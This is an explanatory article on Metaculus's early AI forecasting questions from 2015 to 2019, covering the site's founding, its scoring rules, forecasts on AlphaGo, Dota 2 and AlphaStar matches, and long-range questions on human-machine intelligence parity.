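# AI forecasting questions on Metaculus, 2015 to 2019

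## How Metaculus began and how its questions worked

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events. They give a probability that something will happen, or a spread of dates on which it might, and the site combines their answers into a single forecast. After the event, it scores everyone who took part. The site opened in late 2015 with questions on science, politics and economics, and soon added questions on artificial intelligence. An early one was whether Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo would beat the champion Lee Sedol, and a later series, AI Milestones, gathered several more. Forecasters do not trade with one another as they would in a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as the forecast.

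### The founders and the first users

Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, both physicists at the University of California, Santa Cruz, built Metaculus with Max Wainwright, a former postdoctoral researcher. They took its name from the Mentaculus, a fictional probability map of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*. In 2014 Aguirre had helped to start the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. The institute's podcast page *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017) lists him as a founder of both the institute and Metaculus. He told Filan (2025) that he had started Metaculus partly to serve the institute, because people who hope to steer the future need some idea of what is likely to happen and who is good at predicting it.

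Aguirre (2016) set out the reasoning in *Predicting the Future (of Life)*, a few weeks after the site opened. Aguirre imagines a scientist who fears that runaway global warming could turn Earth into another Venus. The scientist asks an expert whether the chance is 0.0001%, 1% or 10%, and the expert will say only that it isn't very likely. That answer doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on the danger, or whether to worry more about nuclear war or a hostile AI.

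Aguirre proposed breaking a large, rare event into smaller ones that are easier to judge. For a nuclear war, he asked whether ethnic Russians would protest in Estonia, whether NATO would then send more troops, whether demonstrators would die and whether fighting would follow. Together, the answers give a probability for one path to war, and enough such paths would make a rough map of possible futures. This would require many people, a way to find the best forecasters among them, and a system to combine and correct their forecasts. Aguirre was encouraged by the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study with US government funding, which had found that skill at prediction persists and that people can train it.

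Worry about AI was part of the motive. In an early interview, Aguirre told Ronson in *The Crowd Sees Tomorrow Coming* that if an AI apocalypse were a tenth as likely as climate change to cause a catastrophe, it should get about a tenth of the money. The site did not serve the institute quite as he had planned. He later told Filan that the forecasts had been of "surprisingly little" use to it, and that the valuable part was turning a vague concern into a question with a definite answer.

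Some of the first users came from the founders' own circles. AAVSO's *Scientific prediction markets* (2015), a forum notice of 30 December, told members of the American Association of Variable Star Observers, many of them amateur astronomers, about the new site and its questions about planets. It introduced Laughlin as an old friend of the association. About 1,300 people had registered by mid-2016, according to Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind*, and a Yale profile put the number at about 3,000 late that year. By August 2017, some readers of Slate Star Codex, a blog followed by people interested in forecasting, were using the site. Users made predictions unpaid because they enjoyed it, and they had not been chosen for their knowledge of AI. The numbers were also small compared with later activity. Metaculus (2022) announced in September of that year that it had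 passed a million predictions on more than 6,000 questions.

### From proposal to resolution

For example, one question from the site's first months was whether, by 1 July 2016, a "biohacker" would create a new life form that enters the ecosystem.

Under the rules in Metaculus's current FAQ, any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators choose which proposals to run and edit the wording. Most of the effort goes into the resolution criteria, the written rules for how and when the question is settled. For the biohacker question, these would have to cover who counts as a biohacker, how new the life form must be, and what evidence would show it had entered the ecosystem. The FAQ gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question. Its suggested alternative is about the country's score in a named report for a named year.

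In 2016, once a question opened, users read the background notes, chose a probability on a slider from 0 to 100 percent, and could argue their case in the comments. Users can make a forecast and revise it as often as they like until the closing date.

Old questions could close to new forecasts well before the event. Metaculus used to advise authors to close a question between half and two-thirds of the way from its opening to its resolution, and dropped the advice when it changed its scoring. Under that advice, a question that opened on 1 January and resolved on 1 July would have closed between 1 April and 1 May, so the crowd's final forecast would have missed the last two to three months of news.

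In the last step, resolution, an administrator checks what happened against the question's criteria and enters the answer. If the outcome becomes known before the planned closing date, the administrator can move the closing time back to when it was still uncertain, so that nobody gains by forecasting what has already happened. Some questions can't be answered because reports conflict or the wording doesn't cover what happened. Up to 2019, all of these resolved as "Ambiguous"; Metaculus added a separate label for faulty questions, "Annulled", in April 2023. Metaculus does not score either kind, so they are left out of any record of accuracy.

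The biohacker question is binary, meaning that the answer is yes or no, and the forecast is the probability of yes. A date question asks when something will happen. The user draws a curve over a range of dates, higher where the event seems more likely, and the area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the event falls between them. The usual summary is the median, the date with half of the probability before it and half after. A median of 2030 doesn't imply confidence in that year, since the forecaster may also think 2025 and 2045 quite possible. Many date questions also have an open upper end, where users can put probability on "later than the last date shown".

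### Two ways to combine the forecasts

The number on a question page is normally the community prediction, a median of users' current forecasts. Using a median limits the effect of a single extreme forecast. If three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, the unweighted median is 60%. If the lowest forecast drops to 1%, the median stays at 60%, whereas the average would fall from 53% to 47%. Metaculus today counts only each user's latest forecast and gives newer forecasts more weight than older ones, so the community prediction can change as users' opinions change.

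Taking the median of users' forecasts does not correct an error that most of them share. Science News reported an early check of more than 2,000 user predictions, in which events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time, as they should when forecasts are well calibrated. Aguirre told Ronson that only about 85% to 90% of the events users called 99% certain happened. Forecasts of 1% and 5% did not have this problem.

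In June 2017 the site introduced a second aggregate, the Metaculus prediction, to deal with problems of this kind. It gives more weight to users with good track records and adjusts for their habitual errors. The gain was small, at least for questions that resolved in 2021. For those, Metaculus reports a Brier score, a measure of error explained below, of 0.107 for the Metaculus prediction and 0.108 for the community prediction. The site retired the second aggregate in November 2024. For questions that closed before June 2017, any Metaculus prediction was calculated later, so forecasters could not have consulted it at the time.

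Both aggregates depend on people thinking for themselves, which the early site made harder than necessary. In the comments under Slate Star Codex's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* (2017), the blog's author, Scott Alexander, complained that he had to cover the screen with his hand to avoid seeing the crowd's forecast before forming his own. Another user feared that the first forecasts would sway later ones. For this reason, Metaculus now hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens. A hundred forecasts from 2016 or 2017 may therefore represent well under a hundred independent opinions.

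### Scores and odds

The simplest measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. In June 2016 the Metaculus crowd gave Britain a 32% chance of voting to leave the European Union. Britain voted to leave, so the forecast scored (0.32 − 1)² ≈ 0.46. When Science News raised the case, Aguirre replied that the site exists to supply probabilities, and that an event with a 32% chance ought to happen about one time in three. One referendum is not enough to tell whether 32% was a good estimate.

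Metaculus itself has always built its scores on a different rule, the log score. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better and 0 is perfect. The two rules differ most near certainty:

| Forecast | Odds | Brier if it happens | Brier if it doesn't | Log if it happens | Log if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
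| 90% | 9 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.3 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |

Sylvain (2023) writes in *Scores and medals*, a notebook on the site, that Metaculus chose the log score because it wants to forecast rare and serious events, and the log score is more sensitive than the Brier score below 10% and above 90%. If a forecaster moves from 99% to 99.9% and turns out to be wrong, the Brier score hardly changes, but the log score falls by 2.3.

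The odds in the table are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p). Odds show differences that are hard to see in percentages. Going from 70% to 80% raises the odds from about 2.3 to 4, less than a doubling, while going from 1% to 10% multiplies them by eleven. Aguirre made much the same point to Filan, saying that the difference between 70% and 80% almost never changes a decision, while the difference between 1% and 10% is huge and people tend to miss it.

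Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best average score by giving their honest opinion. Some rules that look fair are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a die roll where the score is the probability a user gave to the right answer. The true chance of a six is 17%, but a user who says 5% averages 0.80, while a user who says 17% averages only 0.72. Under the log score, the honest user does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

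The log score for a date question depends on the height of the forecaster's curve at the date when the event occurred, so a narrow curve can score higher than a wide one but also much lower. If a flat curve over the whole range has height 1, a curve three times as high at the right date scores ln 3, or about 1.1, and one a fifth as high scores about −1.6.

Users of the early site saw a points total rather than either of these numbers. The old scoring page, which Metaculus has kept online, describes two parts. The constant part rewarded a user for being right, whatever others thought. The relative part compared the user with the crowd. In its logarithmic form, it was the user's log score minus the crowd's, scaled so that a correct 99% against a crowd at 50% earned 100 points. A user at 90% facing a crowd at 60% would gain about 59 points if the event happened and lose about 203 if it didn't.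 Someone who copied the crowd got nothing from this part. The site also blended in a second formula modelled on betting, and gave the relative part more weight as more people forecast.

Points added up over questions, so they measured activity as well as skill. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported a complaint in 2021 that users gained points on many questions even when they were completely wrong, and that picking numbers at random on a thousand questions could earn more points than researching one question for an hour. Aguirre defended the design, arguing that the site is more useful when it collects more forecasts and that accurate users still earned more. The design makes sense as a way to encourage participation, but a high place in the old rankings is poor evidence that a user forecast well.

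### How to read an archived question page

The archived page of Metaculus' question *By July 1, 2016 will a 'biohacker' create a new life form* shows that it resolved No. The page lists 98 forecasters and a community prediction of 11%, with "5% - 20%" beside it, most likely the range of the middle half of the forecasts.

Metaculus includes only each user's latest forecast in the community prediction and accepts none after a question closes, so the figure on a closed page, such as the 11%, should normally be the last one before the close. It doesn't show what users thought when the question opened. The dated forecast history is needed to tell how early they came to expect an outcome.

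Below that, the page shows a "baseline" score of 10.5 and a "peer" score of 21.9. Forecasters in 2016 saw neither, because Metaculus introduced both scores in November 2023. At the same time, it awarded medals going back to the site's founding and moved the old points to a section for legacy scores. The baseline score is a log score rescaled so that a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. The peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, times 100. The crowd's peer score is usually positive, because the median forecast beats most of the forecasters who contribute to it.

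Both scores are averages over the whole time a question was open. A constant forecast of 11% on an event that did not happen would have a Brier score of 0.012 and a baseline score of about 83. The page shows a baseline score of 10.5, roughly what a constant forecast of 46% would have earned. The crowd's forecast may have been far from 11% for much of the time the question was open, or periods that count as zero may have lowered the average. The page has no dates that would show which explanation is right.

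## Forecasts about games, from AlphaGo to AlphaStar

Games suited Metaculus because a match has a date and a winner, so users could learn within months whether they were right. Between December 2015 and January 2019, they forecast contests at Go, Angry Birds, Dota 2 and StarCraft II, some of them in questions from the AI Milestones series. The AI company DeepMind beat professionals at Go and StarCraft II in private before it told the public.

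### Go and the Fan Hui match

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. It has far more possible positions than chess, and in 2015 no program was known to have beaten a professional without a handicap. Crazy Stone, one of the best programs, had beaten the professional Norimoto Yoda only with a four-stone head start. On 22 December 2015, a Metaculus user, Adrian (2015), posted the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*. It would resolve Yes if an AI beat a professional in an official game without a handicap during 2016. The background notes mentioned that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had hinted at a breakthrough.

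A dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning data, records the daily forecasts. They started at 25% and stood at 32% on 27 January 2016, just before DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. They rose to 59% a day later and 76% by the close on 1 March. Metaculus shows a higher final figure, a community prediction of 90% from 131 forecasters, with the middle half between 77% and 96%. The dataset's series looks like a plain average, which would still include users who forecast low in December and never came back. The community prediction is a median, so those users affect it less. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes the change as a jump from 30% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 21.

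The Fan Hui match did not settle the question because it took place in the wrong year. According to CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, AlphaGo won it 5–0 in October 2015, two months before the question opened. DeepMind had also held the match behind closed doors, and Astral Codex Ten recounts that users debated whether it was official enough to count. But a program that could beat Fan could probably beat another professional in public, and DeepMind had arranged for AlphaGo to play Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March. AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March, and Metaculus resolved the question as Yes on 15 March.

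The page shows a baseline score of −4.4 for the crowd, which reflects how late it became confident. A constant forecast of 90% would have earned about 85, on the scale where a constant 50% earns 0. The question was open for 36 days before the announcement and 34 days after it. A crowd at 30% before the announcement and 90% after it would have scored about 3, close to the actual figure.

### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

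Metaculus also had a question on the Lee Sedol match, with forecasts starting on 28 January. It would resolve Yes if AlphaGo won at least three of five official games or Lee conceded, and No if AlphaGo lost or the match was unfinished by 1 April. The average forecast in the Hugging Face dataset began at 75% and gradually fell to 61% on 8 March, the day before the first game.

Go players were more doubtful that AlphaGo would win. Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional, on a scale that runs to 9, and Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that experts thought Lee might still win. Hyung Gu Lynn, in a memo for the University of British Columbia written when AlphaGo led 2–0, wrote that top professionals, including Lee, had expected an overwhelming human victory. The Metaculus crowd, most of whom were probably not strong Go players, forecast the match better by leaning towards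 AlphaGo.

A larger crowd reached nearly the same view on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 571 forecasters, compared with an average of 160 on the site's older questions. On 8 March, the crowd gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning. The final forecast on the page is 98%, but the question stayed open until 12 March, by which time AlphaGo had won two games, so that figure is weak evidence of what people expected before the match.

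After those two games a new question opened on Metaculus: Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* The community prediction was 25%, from 73 forecasters. If Lee had the same chance in each game, independently of the others, 25% over three games works out at about 9% per game:

1 − (1 − 0.09)³ ≈ 0.25

The middle half of users' forecasts ranged widely, from 10% to 59%, implying a chance of about 3% to 26% per game. Lee lost the third game but won the fourth on 13 March, so the question resolved as Yes. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) attributes the win to a brilliant 78th move by Lee, which AlphaGo followed with a mistake. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

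The low forecast was defensible. Before the match, nobody outside DeepMind knew how much AlphaGo had improved since October, and a forecast near 60% could reflect a good chance that it was much stronger than Lee and a smaller chance that it was weaker. Two straight wins made it far more likely that AlphaGo was much stronger. They gave less information about whether it had a weakness that a player of Lee's strength could find in three more games.

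### The argument over whether AlphaGo was a surprise

Years later, people who disagreed about how suddenly AI advances argued over these forecasts. Some remembered that superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's name for its most accurate participants, had put AlphaGo's chance against Lee at about 20%. Others replied that the crowds had favoured AlphaGo, with Good Judgment Open at 65% on the eve of the match and Metaculus at about 64%. The first group answered that anyone can join those sites, and that they remembered the forecast of superforecasters in particular.

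At least one superforecaster gave AlphaGo a very low chance of winning, 8%. In the comments on Good Judgment Open in February 2016, another user questioned this forecast and described a bet that would pay $2 if Lee won and lose $3 if AlphaGo won. If p is AlphaGo's chance of winning, the expected profit in dollars is 2(1 − p) − 3p, or 2 − 5p, which is positive when p is below 40% and equals $1.60 when p is 8%. The superforecaster agreed that the bet would be an easy choice but declined to make it, and said that part of the 8% was "playing the game". The forecast may therefore have been lower than the person's real opinion, and one comment thread is not enough to establish what superforecasters as a group believed.

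On Metaculus, the surprise came in January, when the Fan Hui result came out, rather than in March. Even then, the earlier 30% forecast covered only 2016, and a 30% chance each year gives a 51% chance within two years. CNRS News reported that the AI field had expected such a win to take about ten years. Users who answered this question seem to have been less surprised than many specialists, perhaps because the background notes had pointed them to Hassabis's hint.

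### Angry Birds and Dota 2

The next two forecasts were too favourable to AI. In the annual Angry Birds contest, programs play a game in which they launch birds from a slingshot at pigs sheltering in small buildings, and the best programs then face human players. It is hard to calculate how a building will fall, so a program has to plan without knowing exactly what each shot will do. Metaculus' *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (2016) opened on 6 October. Its 70 forecasters ended at 60%, with the middle half between 54% and 70%. The question closed on 1 June 2017 and resolved as No on 22 September. In line with the site's old advice, it had closed about two-thirds of the way to its resolution, so users could not update their forecasts in the last sixteen weeks.

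Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI built OpenAI Five, a system that played all five positions on a team, and entered it in exhibition games at The International, the game's main championship, in August 2018. On the Metaculus question *Will OpenAI Five win the majority of its DotA 2 matches*, 48 forecasters gave it an 89% chance, with the middle half of forecasts between 75% and 95%. OpenAI Five lost both games, first to the professional team paiN Gaming and then to a team of Chinese veterans.

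A public test on 5 August may have made the users too confident. OpenAI Five beat a team of commentators and former professionals 2–1, and both wins were one-sided. But that team was weaker than a current professional side, and OpenAI Five lost the third game after the audience chose its characters, a sign that it was vulnerable in unfamiliar positions. The rules also changed from one courier per player, a unit that delivers equipment and that opponents could not kill, to a single courier per team at The International that opponents could kill. A forecaster who counted the August result as a win against professionals under nearly the same conditions would have reached a probability of around 89%.

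A constant forecast of about 81% would have earned the baseline score of −142.5. The crowd probably became more confident as the championship approached.

### StarCraft II and AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. In the Metaculus question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat* of a professional human at the game, 258 forecasters predicted the date. Their median was 8 August 2019, with half of the probability between 29 January 2019 and 29 July 2020. The question resolved at 24 January 2019, six and a half months before the median and five days before the start of that range.

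This was a moderate error. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, a quarter of events should come before the middle range. The crowd's baseline score of 22.5 was better than a flat curve over the available dates would have earned. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, described an informal survey of colleagues, friends and members of a Facebook group, with similar findings. On average, respondents said the result had come less than a year earlier than they expected. But they answered after the event, and Korzekwa warned that the questions were not worded carefully enough to conclude much from the answers.

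The date, 24 January 2019, is when DeepMind announced the results. Its program, AlphaStar, had beaten the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 on 19 December, but DeepMind had kept both results secret. Public information suggested that the program was not ready. Korzekwa records that on 3 November the project's co-leader, Oriol Vinyals, declined the idea of a match that day because the research was still at an early stage. A user forecasting in early January 2019 had to estimate when a program would be good enough, whether it had already won, and when its makers would announce the result.

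The same problem affected the Go question, although the secret match in that case could not itself have resolved the question Yes. DeepMind announced the Fan Hui match more than three months after it was played, and the MaNa match 36 days after. In both cases an outsider might have judged the state of AI well and still missed the date by weeks or months, while a DeepMind employee could have forecast with information outsiders lacked.

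#### Was the win impressive?

Metaculus counted AlphaStar's wins as an impressive defeat of its human opponents, but many players thought the program had an unfair advantage because of its speed and its view of the map.

Players measure speed in actions per minute. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) put the program's average at about 280, below MaNa's 390, and its average reaction time at 350 milliseconds. But an average doesn't show what the actions accomplish. Korzekwa found that in the second game against MaNa, MaNa's fastest five seconds averaged 615 actions per minute and the program's averaged 495. During those seconds, MaNa was switching rapidly between groups of units early in the game, which achieved little, while AlphaStar was directing a battle.

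Korzekwa then examined 15 recorded games between professionals. Their five-second peaks in combat were usually between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and he found no clear case above about 450 after excluding repeated clicks and commands unrelated to the fighting. He found 14 cases in which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 for five seconds of combat, and six in which it averaged more than 500 for over five seconds, without a wasted or inaccurate click. He concluded that AlphaStar probably won because of its speed, but cautioned that an exact comparison is difficult.

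The other objection was that AlphaStar did not have to move a camera. A human player sees one part of the map at a time and spends actions moving the view, but in the ten secret games AlphaStar received data on every visible unit across the whole map at once. DeepMind later trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it live on 24 January, in the only game AlphaStar played on the day the question resolved. That version had trained for only seven days, and DeepMind internally rated it almost level with the original. DeepMind took the similar ratings as evidence that AlphaStar had won through better decisions and not faster clicking. However, comparing the two versions tests the effect of the camera and leaves the objection about speed largely unanswered.

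In October 2019, DeepMind presented a new version of AlphaStar with tighter limits on speed and camera movement. It could play all three of the game's races, up from one in the first version. DeepMind said in Fortune's *artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game starcraft 2* (2019) that the new version could defeat 99.8% of human players, and Vinyals estimated that between 50 and 100 people could still beat it. Irpan (2019) noted in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* that it both won and lost games against professionals, and that observers still saw gaps in its knowledge of the game. Scientific American quoted the AI researcher Dave Churchill, who thought it remained vulnerable to strategies it had not encountered.

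After these results, SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 (2019) asked a stricter question in November 2019, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* It resolved four years later as "more than 30 Nov 2023", the end of its range. Much of the difference from the first question comes from the standard of opponent, so the January 2019 date should not be read as the date when AI surpassed humans at StarCraft II.

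### Scoring the forecasts

Four of these questions had yes-or-no answers and a community prediction at closing, which makes it possible to compare them:

| Question | Closing forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats a Go professional in 2016 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | −4.4 |
| Lee Sedol wins one of three remaining games | 25% | Yes | 0.56 | −109.3 |
| AI wins the 2017 Angry Birds challenge | 60% | No | 0.36 | −42.6 |
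| OpenAI Five wins most of its matches | 89% | No | 0.79 | −142.5 |

The crowd's mean Brier score is 0.43, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. All four baseline scores, which cover the whole time each question was open, are also negative.

If the four closing forecasts had been accurate probabilities and the outcomes independent, a mean this bad or worse would have come up about 3% of the time. This is weak evidence of overconfidence because the four forecasts are not a random sample, and a single game result could have changed the verdict. OpenAI Five's loss accounts for almost half of the total error. If it had won, the mean would have been 0.24, slightly better than forecasting 50% every time.

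The mean also depends on which questions are included. The 61% forecast that AlphaGo would win its match would have a Brier score of 0.15. Metaculus' *Will the SAIDA Starcraft bot win the Student Starcraft AI Tournament?* (2019) ended at 50% and resolved as No, for a score of 0.25. Adding both lowers the mean to 0.35. These questions also leave out important results, such as Libratus's poker win in January 2017. The Carnegie Mellon University program beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

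Closing scores also depend on when a question closes. The final Go forecast scored 0.01, but the 30% forecast from before the Fan Hui announcement would have scored 0.49. Using that score instead raises the mean for the four questions to 0.55. Angry Birds forecasters had to commit months before the answer, while those judging Lee's remaining games had just watched him lose twice, and a single average doesn't account for this difference.

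## The first long-range questions about human-level AI

The game questions resolved within months or a few years. In December 2016 Metaculus also began to ask about human-level AI, which might be decades away or might never arrive. These questions needed a definition of "human-level". Aguirre wrote the two main ones. In one, he asked whether a machine would outscore graduate students in a two-hour examination before 2040. In the other, from January 2020, he asked when the first "weakly general" AI would appear.

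### The AI Milestones series

On 2 January 2017 Metaculus announced AI Milestones, a series of 16 questions with more to follow. In the announcement, Metaculus' *When will AI arrive?*, Aguirre wrote that credible researchers' estimates for human-level AI ranged from ten years to "never". The questions fell into five groups:

| Group | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Robots with human fine-motor skills, robots for general assembly, self-driving trucks and taxis |
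| Language and office work | A chatbot prize, speech transcription, simple programming |
| Games | Poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft II, World Cup football |
| Tests of intelligence | The Loebner Prize, the Winograd Schema Challenge, an examination against three people |
| Self-programming | AI that can write programs as capable as the people who build AI systems |

The Loebner Prize was a contest based on the Turing test, in which judges converse with programs and people and try to tell them apart. A Winograd schema is a sentence containing a pronoun that takes some common sense to interpret. In "The jug didn't fit on the shelf because it was too wide", "it" refers to the jug, but changing "wide" to "narrow" makes "it" refer to the shelf. Aguirre thought that a system able to pass the self-programming test could almost certainly improve itself, or at least lead to a very rapid spread of human-level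 systems.

He hoped to collect forecasts from people with insight into AI, follow how the forecasts changed over the years, and give more weight to users with good track records. The short-range questions helped with the weighting because nobody can score a forecast about 2040 for many years, but a user who has done well on questions about poker and speech transcription has shown some forecasting skill. It is much less clear that this skill carries over to events decades away.

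Aguirre did not think that expertise in AI was enough to forecast it well. He told the Future of Life Institute in July 2017 that some users knew a tremendous amount about a subject but were terrible at forecasting it. He said that as a physicist he knew a lot about black holes, but someone who had studied citation counts would be better at predicting how many citations a paper about them would get. He also worried about what would happen if the AI questions worked too well. If the site convinced him that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was likely within ten years, he would want to think about how governments and companies might react before telling everyone.

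### A translation score in place of translation

Metaculus' *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score"*, which opened on 7 August 2017, asked when a program would translate from English to French as accurately as a professional. Its author measured this with BLEU, a score that IBM researchers introduced in 2002. According to NIST, the US standards agency, BLEU counts the sequences of words that a machine's translation shares with one or more good human translations of the same text. The score runs from 0 to 1, though researchers often multiply it by 100.

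The method is cheap and gives everyone the same answer, but it measures meaning only indirectly. Suppose the human translation is "The meeting was postponed until Friday." A machine's incorrect translation, "The meeting was cancelled until Friday," shares more word sequences with it than the correct translation "They put the meeting off to Friday."

According to the question's background notes, the best English-French system scored 40.56 and professional translators scored about 50. The author set the threshold at 45, roughly midway between the two. A program could therefore resolve the question while scoring well below the professional standard in its title, and it needed to handle only one pair of languages.

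The threshold was reached on 2 October 2018, after the question had closed to forecasts on 3 August. According to Metaculus, the 160 forecasters' median prediction was January 2021, more than two years too late, and the middle 50% of the probability fell between August 2019 and August 2023.

BLEU can err in the other direction too. Some translation systems learn partly from back-translation, in which a program translates ordinary French text into English to produce extra training examples. *On the evaluation of machine translation systems trained with back translation* found that professional translators preferred the output of such systems because it was more fluent, but that BLEU did not capture this preference. The human translations used for comparison had the slightly unnatural style of translated text, so a more natural sentence could match them less well. The paper recommended adding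 a separate measure of fluency. A BLEU score of 45 is therefore poor evidence about whether machines had caught up with professionals, even though the question had a clear answer.

### The parity examination

On 1 December 2016, a month before the announcement, Aguirre (username Anthony) opened the most ambitious of the Milestones questions, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016). He defined parity by an examination.

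Three expert interviewers put the same questions to a machine and three graduate students over two hours, using text, images, speech or other electronic means. The students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, come from the top 25 research universities on a recognised list. Someone other than the interviewers chooses them. The interviewers may ask anything and should design the questions to favour the students. The machine and the students have full internet access but can't consult other people, and a neutral third party marks the answers without knowing who gave them. The question resolves Yes if a machine outscores at least two of the three students before 2040.

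This is a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. Because the interviewers choose new questions, a machine can't pass by memorising a published set. But each student is an expert in only one field, so a machine with broad knowledge has an advantage unless the interviewers allow for it. Two hours is also too short to test whether a machine could carry out a research project over several months, and the examination involves no physical work.

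The rules date from a time when students with internet access would mainly have used a search engine. They assume that the students can't reach the machine under test online, but they don't mention other AI systems. Manifold, a site where users bet with play money, has a version of the question called *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*. Its rules forbid consulting other AI systems and call for the organisers to remove AI-written answers from search results where they can. If nobody holds the examination, its author will resolve the question to the probability that an existing system could pass. The Metaculus question requires a machine to win "such a test", so a machine could have the ability for years before anyone held the test.

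This forecast was intended to follow opinion over time, but dated readings from 2016 to 2019 are hard to find. The best clue is a later question by Tamay Besiroglu about jumps in the parity forecast, in which the worked examples start at 60% and go up to 90%. An author would probably pick examples near or above the current figure, so the crowd may have been at around 60%, but this is a guess from a few examples.

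The forecast was much higher by October 2024. The median of 1,386 forecasters on Anthony's question was 97.5%, but the mean was only 83.2%. These figures imply that the lower half of the forecasts averaged between 66% and 69%, so a substantial minority had serious doubts that the median doesn't reflect.

In November 2025 the forecast was 96%, with about 2,800 forecasters. This small drop in percentage lowered the odds from 39 to 1 to 24 to 1. The number of forecasters had doubled, so newcomers may account for some of the fall.

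A forecast of 96% may also be too confident. Aguirre said in the 2017 interview that when Metaculus users gave an event a 95% chance, it happened about 80% of the time. His figure came from individual users' forecasts on questions that resolved within the site's first two years, so there is no good way to apply it to a median forecast for 2040.

### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* offers a comparison from the same year. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran the survey with three collaborators. They asked machine learning researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to consider whether such machines were feasible, even if nobody had put them to work.

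*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports pooled results in which researchers in 2016 put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 at 22%, and a new sample in 2019 put it at 18%. Among researchers who took part in both years, the figure fell from about 15% to 8%, so experts seem to have become slightly more cautious in the years when AlphaGo and AlphaStar beat professionals.

If the Metaculus forecast for parity was near 60%, the crowd's odds were about five times those of the 2016 researchers (1.5 against 0.28), but the two groups were forecasting different events. A machine that can do every task better than people can also win a two-hour examination, but a machine that wins the examination may be unable to repair a roof, or may cost more than a human worker. Parity should therefore have the higher probability, and someone could consistently believe both figures. Finding out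 whether Metaculus users were also more optimistic about AI would require asking the same people both questions.

The survey's results are also a reason to distrust small differences in forecasts of this kind. The organisers asked some researchers when machines would be able to do particular jobs, and then when they would be able to do all human jobs. The median answer for a 50% chance of machines doing all jobs was 90 years, compared with 40 years for high-level machine intelligence. These answers are inconsistent, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. When the organisers asked for the probability within 20 years, the median was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all jobs.

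Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, complained that forecasts of high-level machine intelligence rarely specified the level of ability precisely. It suggested asking instead when machines could replace workers of median skill in 70% of occupations, at the same cost as a human and after a year of training. Aguirre's examination is similarly precise, though it leaves out most of what people do at work.

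### Would the forecast jump?

Besiroglu used the parity question to ask how suddenly AI would advance. If progress comes in a few large steps, one developer might get far ahead of the others, and governments would have little time to respond. Nobody can directly settle whether progress has been sudden, so he proposed looking for sudden changes in the forecast. In *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?*, he asked whether the odds on parity would at least triple within some two-month period before the parity question closed.

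The full criteria, which Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* reproduces, require this of both the community prediction and the Metaculus prediction, the aggregate that gave more weight to users with good records. If the forecast starts at 60%, the calculation is:

1. The odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5.
2. Three times 1.5 is 4.5.
3. Odds of 4.5 correspond to a probability of 4.5/(1 + 4.5) = 81.8%.

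To triple its odds, a forecast of p has to reach 3p/(1 + 2p). A forecast of 10% must rise to 25%, and one of 90% to 96.4%. Odds are a sensible scale for this purpose because tripling them represents evidence of the same strength wherever the forecast began. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, the odds triple when new evidence is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't.

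The Go forecast of January 2016 would easily have met this test. But it jumped when DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui, months after the match, so the jump gave little information about whether the research behind the win had advanced suddenly.

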